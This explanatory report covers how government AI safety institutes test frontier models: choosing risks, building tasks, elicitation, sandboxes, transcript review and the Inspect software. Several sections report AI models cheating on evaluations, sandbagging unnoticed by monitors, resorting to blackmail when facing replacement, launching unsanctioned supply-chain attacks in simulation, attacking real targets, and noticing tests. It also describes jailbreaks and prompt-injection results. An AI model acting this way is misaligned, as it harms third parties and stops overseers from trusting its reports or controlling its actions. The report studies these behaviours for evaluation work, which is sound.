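# Government AI safety institutes as setters of evaluation norms without frontier models of their own

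## What government AI safety institutes are and what they lack

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own the same week, and other governments followed. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, known as developers or labs, train these models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No institute trains a frontier model. Developers have adopted some of the institutes' testing methods, although they have far more computing power than any institute and neither British nor American law requires them to.

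Most of the institutes' work is running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what someone can make it do. For instance, an evaluator might measure how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties. It says that evaluations are not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for deployment, and that the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

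### Founding and names

The British and American institutes date from the days around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British one grew out of a team that the prime minister had announced in April 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported that the team was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, at the end of the summit, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, named the US, Singapore and the AI developer Google DeepMind among the partners.

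Ministers wanted such a body partly because most evaluations of the strongest systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. They also said that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that some tests touch on national security and need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The UK government therefore asked the institute to evaluate systems, do basic safety research and exchange information. Its early tests were to cover capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society such as bias and breaches of privacy, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control.

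The White House announced a US AI Safety Institute just after President Biden's executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

Both have since changed their names. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute, which kept the abbreviation AISI. In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. But the same release ruled out a focus on freedom of speech or bias, which had been on the list of subjects in 2023, and announced a new team on criminal misuse.

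The American body has had three names, so this report calls it "the US center". In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the U.S. Department of Commerce explained, and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The six tasks on its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those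 of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". They include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessments of foreign models, and the defence of American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The center may get a fourth name, because in June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

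Other governments built similar bodies, often with British help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, counted them in ten countries besides the UK. In November 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Its membership is slightly smaller, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Singapore and Canada kept "AI Safety Institute" in the names of their bodies. France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), and the European Commission's AI Office does the job for the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation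 and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Within ten months, the British institute, the US center and the Network had all dropped the word "safety" from their names.

### What the institutes do without

Most obviously, the institutes lack frontier models of their own. The AI Security Institute's homepage offers recruits "priority access to top models", but access allows less than possession does. A developer can test its model during training, look at the training data, and return to the same version a year later, while an outside evaluator depends on the developer for what it sees and when. In 2023, British ministers wrote that the institute's research and evaluations would depend on access to frontier systems, and they were counting on the leading companies to extend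 to it a pledge already made to the Taskforce.

Institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download the trained parameters. The US center did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that lost all access to closed models could therefore still study capabilities roughly half a year behind the frontier, at least in this field. But it could not test a closed model before its release, when a warning would be most useful.

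The institutes lack the computing power to train a frontier model of their own. In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the House committee of a worry that as training requires more resources, only large companies would be able to do advanced AI research. He was arguing for a shared computing facility for academics, but the concern also applies to small public bodies. Roll Call reported that Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the US center for fiscal 2026. AISI is better off because it has priority on the AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing capacity that includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. But the UK government offered that capacity for evaluations and safety research, and AISI shares it with other researchers.

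AISI and the US center also lack any legal power to demand a model or block a release. AISI relies on the labs' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it, and only legislation could change that. A clause proposed by the British government in October 2026 would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before other partners receive them. The order expressly avoids creating any mandatory licence or preclearance, according to lawyers in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The EU's AI Office differs because the AI Act gives the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

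*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, draws a useful comparison with car safety. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national standards. AISI and the US center can run similar tests on a model if its developer gives them access, and they can publish the results, but they cannot prescribe standards.

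### Evaluation norms and the signs of uptake

The institutes can influence what everyone regards as proper testing. An evaluation norm is a shared expectation about how developers and outside evaluators test models and report the results, which developers meet although no law forces them to. One example is letting an outside body examine a model before its release. If a statute required this, it would be a legal obligation, and a regulator could punish a company that skipped it. A formal technical standard is a written text that a standards organisation agrees on by a fixed procedure, and an auditor can check a company against it. Such standards are often voluntary (the US center's tasks include helping industry to develop them), so they differ from norms in having an agreed text rather than in having legal force.

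Norms and habits are harder to tell apart from outside, since in both cases a company does the same thing each time. Nobody asks why a developer has dropped a habit, but when it drops a norm, other labs, journalists or officials want an explanation, and the developer usually feels that it owes one.

Setting norms was part of the British plan from the start. The UK government saw a role for the state in supporting "greater standardisation" and promoting good practice in evaluation. An institute can succeed at this to varying degrees, and four signs of uptake, ordered from weak to strong, help show how far others have adopted a practice.

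1. Others use the tool. Several national institutes and independent evaluators run Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluations, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Free software costs little to adopt, and its users may disagree with AISI about what is worth testing.
2. Developers repeat the method. A lab that copies an institute's way of testing spends staff time on it, and if it publishes the results it lets outsiders compare them with those of its rivals.
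3. A finding changes a release. The developer delays a model, repairs a weakness or strengthens a safeguard because of what the institute found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but a vulnerability found is not yet a vulnerability fixed.
4. A rule or contract demands the practice. It then reaches developers whom nobody had persuaded.

The four signs are ordered by how much adoption demands of the developer and how hard it is to reverse. At the top of the scale, where a law requires a practice, developers may be following it only because they must, so their compliance is weak evidence that they would have followed it voluntarily. The law is still good evidence that the institute influenced lawmakers, provided that the practice came from the institute. The other three signs depend on the same condition. Labs were testing their own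 models before any institute existed, so a method used by both may have started with either, or at a university.

### Three explanations of their authority

Government AI safety institutes cannot compel developers to change anything, so their authority may come from the developers themselves, who consent to the tests and choose to take the results seriously. Developers may have good reasons to do this, such as free expert scrutiny, a better reputation, or the hope of avoiding stricter rules. If so, a single lab could end an institute's authority over it by withdrawing its own models from testing, and if every lab refused, the institutes could test only open-weight models. A change of government should matter little as long as the labs stay willing.

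Developers may also take an institute seriously because of the state behind it. Governments can legislate, they are large customers, and they know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not. If this is where an institute's authority comes from, that authority depends on political support. An institute that lost its ministers' backing would lose influence, even with the same staff and the same friendly relations with the labs.

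The remaining explanation is that developers may listen to an institute's staff as they would to any respected colleague. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If this explanation is right, the institute's authority depends on its staff's expertise rather than on who sponsors them. A team that left government for a nonprofit would keep most of its influence, and an institute that lost its best people would lose influence even with strong government support.

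In practice these sources can combine. Consent may depend on what a developer expects the state to do next. The American framework of June 2026 is voluntary, but Skadden's lawyers warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A lab that cooperates consents with possible future law in mind. The state may also make use of earlier consent. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that assessments under the same order may build on evaluations that the US center already performs under voluntary agreements. Expertise and consent overlap as well. In 2023 the UK government thanked companies that had offered to lend staff to the new institute, so some of its expertise could come from the firms it was going to test.

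In September 2026 the White House asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. The developers held back their models, which is consistent with the consent explanation, but they did so at a government's request. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI was testing the latest models again after work with both the developers and the US government. That looks more like state power, exercised by the United States rather than by Britain, which runs AISI.

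The US center's experience in 2026 is informative because two possible sources of its authority, its staff and its ties to the state, seem to have changed in opposite directions. A new director lost the job within days in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and other staff left. Former officials cited by ABC News say the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's influence should have shrunk over the year if its authority rests on staff, but might have grown if it rests on the state, unless the White House cared more about controlling the center than strengthening it.

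## How an institute tests a model before release

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its public release. AISI had begun it by February 2024, and late that year it worked with the US center to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and then OpenAI's o1. The evaluators choose which risks to look at, build tasks, try to get the model's best performance, run it on the tasks, read the records of what it did, compare the results with a baseline, and report to the developer. Mistakes can enter at every step and can bias the results in either direction. For example, a computing budget that is too small makes a model look weaker than it is, while a model that cheats looks stronger.

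### Choosing the risks

An institute cannot test for everything, so it concentrates on the worst harms and on those that governments know most about. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examines areas critical to national security and public safety. AISI's first technical results, from May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, models' abilities as agents, and safeguards. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as refusal training and filters.

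Testing for unwanted autonomous behaviour has since become a larger part of the work. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tasks to test for early signs that models can copy themselves without help, and in April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

The danger at this step is that a campaign may measure every risk on its list correctly but miss the one that matters. Institutes learn what to test partly from past failures. AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, followed several incidents in which AI systems had attacked real targets during cyber evaluations, including one of AISI's own.

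### Building the tasks

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. Evaluators ask a model hundreds of questions, and a program scores the answers. In an early AISI test described by Data Phoenix, five models answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions on chemistry and biology. Human experts tried the same questions with web search and up to an hour, and three of the models did about as well as the experts. The questions have to stay private because a model trained on them may have memorized the answers. Even when the questions are new to the model, a high score shows only that it can give correct answers, and guiding someone through months of laboratory work takes much more than that.

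Agent tasks come closer to real work. In a typical cyber task, the evaluators hide a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, inside a simulated system, and the model must find it by exploiting a weakness. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the right string or does not. But such tasks quickly become too easy. The Decoder reported that every current frontier model had been able to solve all of AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026, so those tasks no longer distinguish between strong models.

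A real attack also requires many steps in a row, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest of these. Zero Energy's designers gave it stronger security controls and planted no route in, so a model must find an unintended weakness to succeed. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

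A range is still easier to attack than a real company in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that Zero Energy had no security team watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest of 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A human defender might have interrupted an intruder during that time, but the test cannot show how often this would happen.

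Unlike the tests above, a human uplift study involves users. It measures whether people do better with the model than without it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or only ordinary resources such as web search, then compare how far each group gets. If 30 out of 100 people finished a task without the model and 45 out of 100 finished with it, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence about misuse, since the worry is what a criminal could achieve with a model's help. The same design works for harmless subjects, and in February 2026 AISI reported a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, though. A small study can miss a real effect, volunteers may try less hard than an attacker would, and by the time the results are in, the developer has probably released a stronger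 model.

Evaluators test safeguards by trying to get the model to answer requests it ought to refuse. A trick that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. In February 2026 AISI presented an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A successful attack proves that the safeguards can fail, but an unsuccessful one proves much less, because another team with more time might get through and the developer may change its filters a week later.

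A propensity test evaluates what a model chooses to do in a situation rather than what it is able to do. The evaluators give the model a goal and an opportunity to misbehave, and watch what it does. The design of the scenario can decide the outcome. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers a dispute about an Anthropic study in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail. Lynch, a researcher on the study, described how the team closed off the model's other options until the harmful one was the best remaining. Lynch added that nobody had told the model to do it, since it could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, argued that the team had been open about running a stress test and was not necessarily to blame when others misread it.

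When evaluators build a situation to provoke bad behaviour, a rate of 50% is poor evidence of how often the model behaves that way in ordinary use. It does show that the model will sometimes do so, and evaluators can learn more by testing two models on the same scenarios.

### Elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out its best performance with prompts, tools and computing time. Suppose a model fails a task within a budget of 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but would succeed with five million. A report that the model cannot do the task would be wrong, and an attacker who could pay for more tokens would soon discover that it can.

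AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. AISI later showed that raising the token limit changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast frontier models appear to improve. This last effect probably matters most to governments, which use trends to plan. If newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, a low limit understates their advantage and makes progress look slower than it is.

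Developers have an advantage over institutes because they know how they trained a model and which tools suit it. An institute has to be told this or work it out in the time available. In November 2024, AISI tried to make up for this by offering a bounty for new evaluations and for agent scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps it working on a task. In 2025 it also published a protocol for elicitation experiments so that different teams would run them in a comparable way.

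These tests don't reliably measure a model's abilities if it deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that Astra had underperformed on safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI had already found that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks.) AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Until one of them works reliably, a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one.

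### Running the model

AISI runs agents in sandboxes, virtual machines that isolate them from its other systems. In August 2026, it explained two ways its cyber tests have differed from normal use. It gave agents access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. The aim was to measure what the models can really do. But only the developer can let an outsider turn the filters off, so an institute without that permission would measure the model and its filters together.

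AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the August incident, in which agents acted against real people and organisations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and redesigned tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The new controls might make the results less accurate, because a model that cannot download a tool may fail a task that a real attacker would complete with the same model.

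Chance is another source of error, since the same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but a model that succeeds in only 78% of attempts would do the same about one time in twenty. More runs make the estimate more precise but cost more. AISI has published a tool that continues a test where the estimate is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise.

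Sandboxes also leak information to the models inside them. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, into one of its sandboxes, and despite AISI's countermeasures the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or differently in other ways, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do after release. OpenAI acknowledged such awareness as a limitation of its own alignment tests of Astra.

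### Reading the transcripts

A score records whether the model reached its goal. To find out how, evaluators read the transcript, the full record of the model's reasoning and actions. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation they publish, to make sure cheating has not inflated the score. The US center, then called CAISI, built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

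AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study from July 2026, provides the best evidence on how often this happens. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the scope of the task or against the rules. The label does not imply intent to deceive. The researchers gave models cyber tasks with a hidden flag, each with its own limits and rules, and did not prompt any model to cheat. Another language model then read the transcripts and marked those in which it detected an attempt to cheat.

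All five models in the study tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rates, each based on 475 runs.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

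Some searched the web for solutions, some attacked systems that were not the target, and some probed the evaluation software for the answer. The figures are lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide to be chance, but the order could still change if the monitor misses more cheating by one model than by another. AISI found no clear tendency for stronger models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training matter as well as raw capability.

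In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. An evaluator who looked only at the score would have seen only that the model failed the task.

Two easier ways of detecting cheating did not work well. When AISI asked the models about their attempts to cheat, they did not consistently admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time, though in some cases they may have honestly misunderstood the rules. Reading the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, was not enough either. Models often cheated without reasoning about it, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5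 out of the chain-of-thought analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning. A developer would have had that access, so not having its own model directly limited what the institute could find out.

If every cheating attempt that the monitor caught in GPT-5.4 had succeeded and gone unnoticed, the model's measured success rate could have been up to 14 percentage points too high. AISI believes that no undetected cheating affected its published results, though this is hard to be sure of. It noted that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that also tests frontier models. Checking for cheating also takes time, and AISI warned that pressure to keep up with faster releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to do it.

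### Comparing the results

A score means little without a baseline. Human experts can provide one, as in the chemistry and biology questions, but the result then depends on which experts took part and how long they had. Earlier models are a cheaper baseline. The Decoder reported that on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, but their lead over the other two is much larger and more informative.

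Evaluators can also express such gaps as lengths of time. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. For a government, this lag is roughly the time between a capability first appearing behind a company's safeguards and becoming available to anyone without them.

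The US center has published the most disputable comparisons, because they set American models against Chinese ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Because these models are open-weight, the center can test them after release without the developer's help. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap was wider on security. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. As an agent, it was also 12 times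 as likely to follow malicious instructions inserted to divert it from the user's task.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so the choice of comparisons matters. The security comparison is more reliable, because a gap between 94% and 8% would remain under most changes of method. The claim that DeepSeek's models cost more is weaker, because it rested on a single American model that was 35% cheaper on average at similar performance.

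DeepSeek's own data put its V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then around two months old. In its next major evaluation of the company's models, CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
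| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the last three benchmarks, which are public, but 14 to 17 points behind on the first three, which DeepSeek's report did not feature. One could object that the center picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly. The center replied that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and had not selected any by their results. This is a good answer to the charge that it chose tests after seeing the scores, but the set may still have been unrepresentative. DeepSeek probably did not train on two of the benchmarks, the center's own PortBench and the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private set,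 because they are not public, but outsiders cannot check PortBench for the same reason.

To combine the scores, the center borrowed a method from school testing, item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On the center's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds on any given task about 12 times as high. But the method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every subject, and DeepSeek V4 is strong in mathematics and weak in cyber tasks. The center also weighted its five subjects equally, and a different weighting would give a different number of months. Of the nine benchmarks it lists for this comparison, the only one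 on cyber counts as much as the three on mathematics together, and the center estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

Another objection is that an institute might try harder to elicit strong performance from its own country's models. The center answered that it had used DeepSeek's recommended settings, had reproduced the company's own score on one science benchmark, and had used the same token budgets and scaffolds for every model. It acknowledged that it tends to report lower scores on SWE-Bench Verified than other evaluators do. Equal budgets are fair in one sense, but the same scaffold can suit one model better than another.

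The center reversed its earlier verdict on cost. It excluded American models that were significantly weaker on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, and found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. That finding did not support Lutnick's message, which is some evidence that the center's staff were not working towards a predetermined conclusion.

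AISI's measurements offer a partial outside check. AISI estimated the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months for a pair of open models that included DeepSeek V4-Pro, whereas the center's table ranks cyber among that model's weakest areas. The two institutes used different tasks and methods, which could explain the difference, but it still suggests that such estimates are accurate to within a few months at best. In the same month, the two institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

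### The test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 AISI ran a propensity test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given only a cyber evaluation to complete, would attack targets outside that evaluation. Earlier models served as the baseline. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which took place before the model's public release. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were turned off so that AISI could see what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. To do this safely, AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario. Astra could issue any command and receive a plausible reply without reaching a real system.

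In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out full supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less, did so in none. Astra usually chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it, and then invented identities to submit the code for human review. It often asked for permission first. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as permission, even when it had noted that no human had written the message.

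To check whether its instructions had contributed to the attacks, AISI told the model more plainly that anything not on the list was out of scope and reran the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). AISI had picked those scenarios for their high rates, so a little of the fall may be chance, but most of it must come from the clearer wording. Unclear limits were therefore a large part of the cause. OpenAI made a similar point about AISI's August incident, in which nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Full attacks still occurred in 8% of runs with the clearer instructions, and users will not always write careful ones.

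OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. The company described Astra as better aligned than Sol and reported a new evaluation of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI had based this evaluation on lessons from an earlier incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A developer will naturally train its next model to avoid repeating such an incident, so a test modelled on it may measure how well the model learned to avoid that particular kind of failure. OpenAI later cautioned in the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI tested different scenarios, and a model can be safer than its predecessor in some situations but more dangerous in others.

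The main weakness of AISI's test is that it was a simulation. AISI acknowledged that Astra may have recognised this and acted differently as a result. Evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better when it detects a test, but Astra may have behaved worse, because an attack in a simulation does no real harm. So 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack real projects. The comparison with Sol is more reliable because both models faced the same kind of simulation, although Astra may have been better at noticing it.

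### Reporting to the developer

The last step is to give the results to the developer, who decides what to do about them. The main advantage of testing before release is that there is still time to repair a weakness or add a safeguard. Some results reach the public through the developer. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September, and Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the outside tests in it had already found simulated supply-chain attacks. AISI published its own 32-page report on 28 September, when people had been using the model for weeks.

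People can misread a correct test result. AISI tested both Astra models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards off, and it stated that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. A reader who misses that sentence may conclude that any subscriber could use the models to break into a company network. Readers can also overestimate a model's safety if a developer cites good results from one version and then changes the model or its filters.

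If an institute starts testing an open-weight model after its release, nobody can act on the report as the developer could have before release. DeepSeek cannot recall copies of V4 that people have already downloaded, so the US center's findings are mainly useful to people deciding whether to use the model and to governments preparing for what others may do with it.

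## Inspect, the free software for running evaluations

AISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, a software library that it wrote and released for free in May 2024. A serious test of a model needs code that sends the model its instructions, gives it tools, isolates its actions from other systems, scores its answers and keeps a record. Evaluation teams used to write most of this code from scratch, each in a slightly different way. An institute can write it without training a frontier model, and everyone who uses it starts from the institute's choices about how to run a test.

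### From a puzzle to a logged score

Every evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of problems, usually with the right answer to each. The solver is the method for getting the model's answer, which can range from a single prompt to an agent that takes many steps. The scorer grades the result. An evaluator can swap one part and keep the others, for instance to measure how much a better agent improves results on the same problems.

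The UK AI Security Institute's guide to the software, *Inspect*, includes a small hacking test. Its dataset is a set of puzzles, each with some files and a hidden flag of the form picoCTF{...}. Suppose one puzzle contains a scrambled file. Inspect sets up a sandbox, copies the file into it, and instructs the model to explore the system and submit the flag. The model issues a command to list the files. Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model then writes a few lines of Python to unscramble the file. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches this test's limit of 30 messages. The scorer marks the answer correct if it contains the flag. If the answer is wrong, the model can try again, up to three attempts in all.

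Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests, so the model has no direct control over the sandbox, according to *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Evaluators can choose simple containers, larger networks of containers, or full virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI advises them to decide separately which tools the model gets, how well to protect the host computer, and what the model can reach over the network. A sandbox can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. In the incident of late July 2026, which AISI reported in August, no agent broke out of the sandbox, but AISI had deliberately left the network open. Under the commitments in AISI's *Incident Report*, staff must now justify open network access in cyber tests, where it used to be standard.

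When the run ends, Inspect writes a log. According to documentation from the UK AI Security Institute, the log records the input, the model's output, the right answer and the score for each problem, as well as the overall results, the tokens used and any errors for the whole run. A viewer displays the full exchange of messages, so someone who doubts a failure can check whether the model misunderstood the problem, reached the message limit, or lacked a tool that the sandbox should have contained.

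The log of an agent that worked for hours takes a long time to read. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in October 2026 to help with this. The tool uses language models to turn a long transcript into an interactive report. Because those models can misread a transcript, the report lets the reviewer check their judgements against the original passages.

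### Comparing two models

Suppose model A solves 62 of 100 problems and model B solves 70. Either score might differ on another 100 problems of the same kind, and the standard error measures by how much. For a success rate p on n problems, it is √(p(1−p)/n). That gives √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 4.9 percentage points, for model A and about 4.6 for model B.

The difference between the models is 8 points. If an evaluator treats the two runs as independent, the standard error of that difference is √(4.9² + 4.6²), or about 6.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −5 to 21 points. Zero lies well inside this interval, so the result does not show that B is better. At these success rates, the evaluator would need about 270 problems for the interval to exclude zero.

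But the runs are not independent, since both models worked on the same problems and some problems are hard for any model. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, recommend comparing the models problem by problem. The evaluator subtracts A's score from B's on each problem, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n. The resulting standard error depends on how many of the same problems both models solve. In both rows below, A scores 62 and B scores 70.

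| Pattern | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same problems | 60 | 2 | 10 | 28 | 3.4 points | 1 to 15 |
| Often different problems | 46 | 16 | 24 | 14 | 6.3 points | −4 to 20 |

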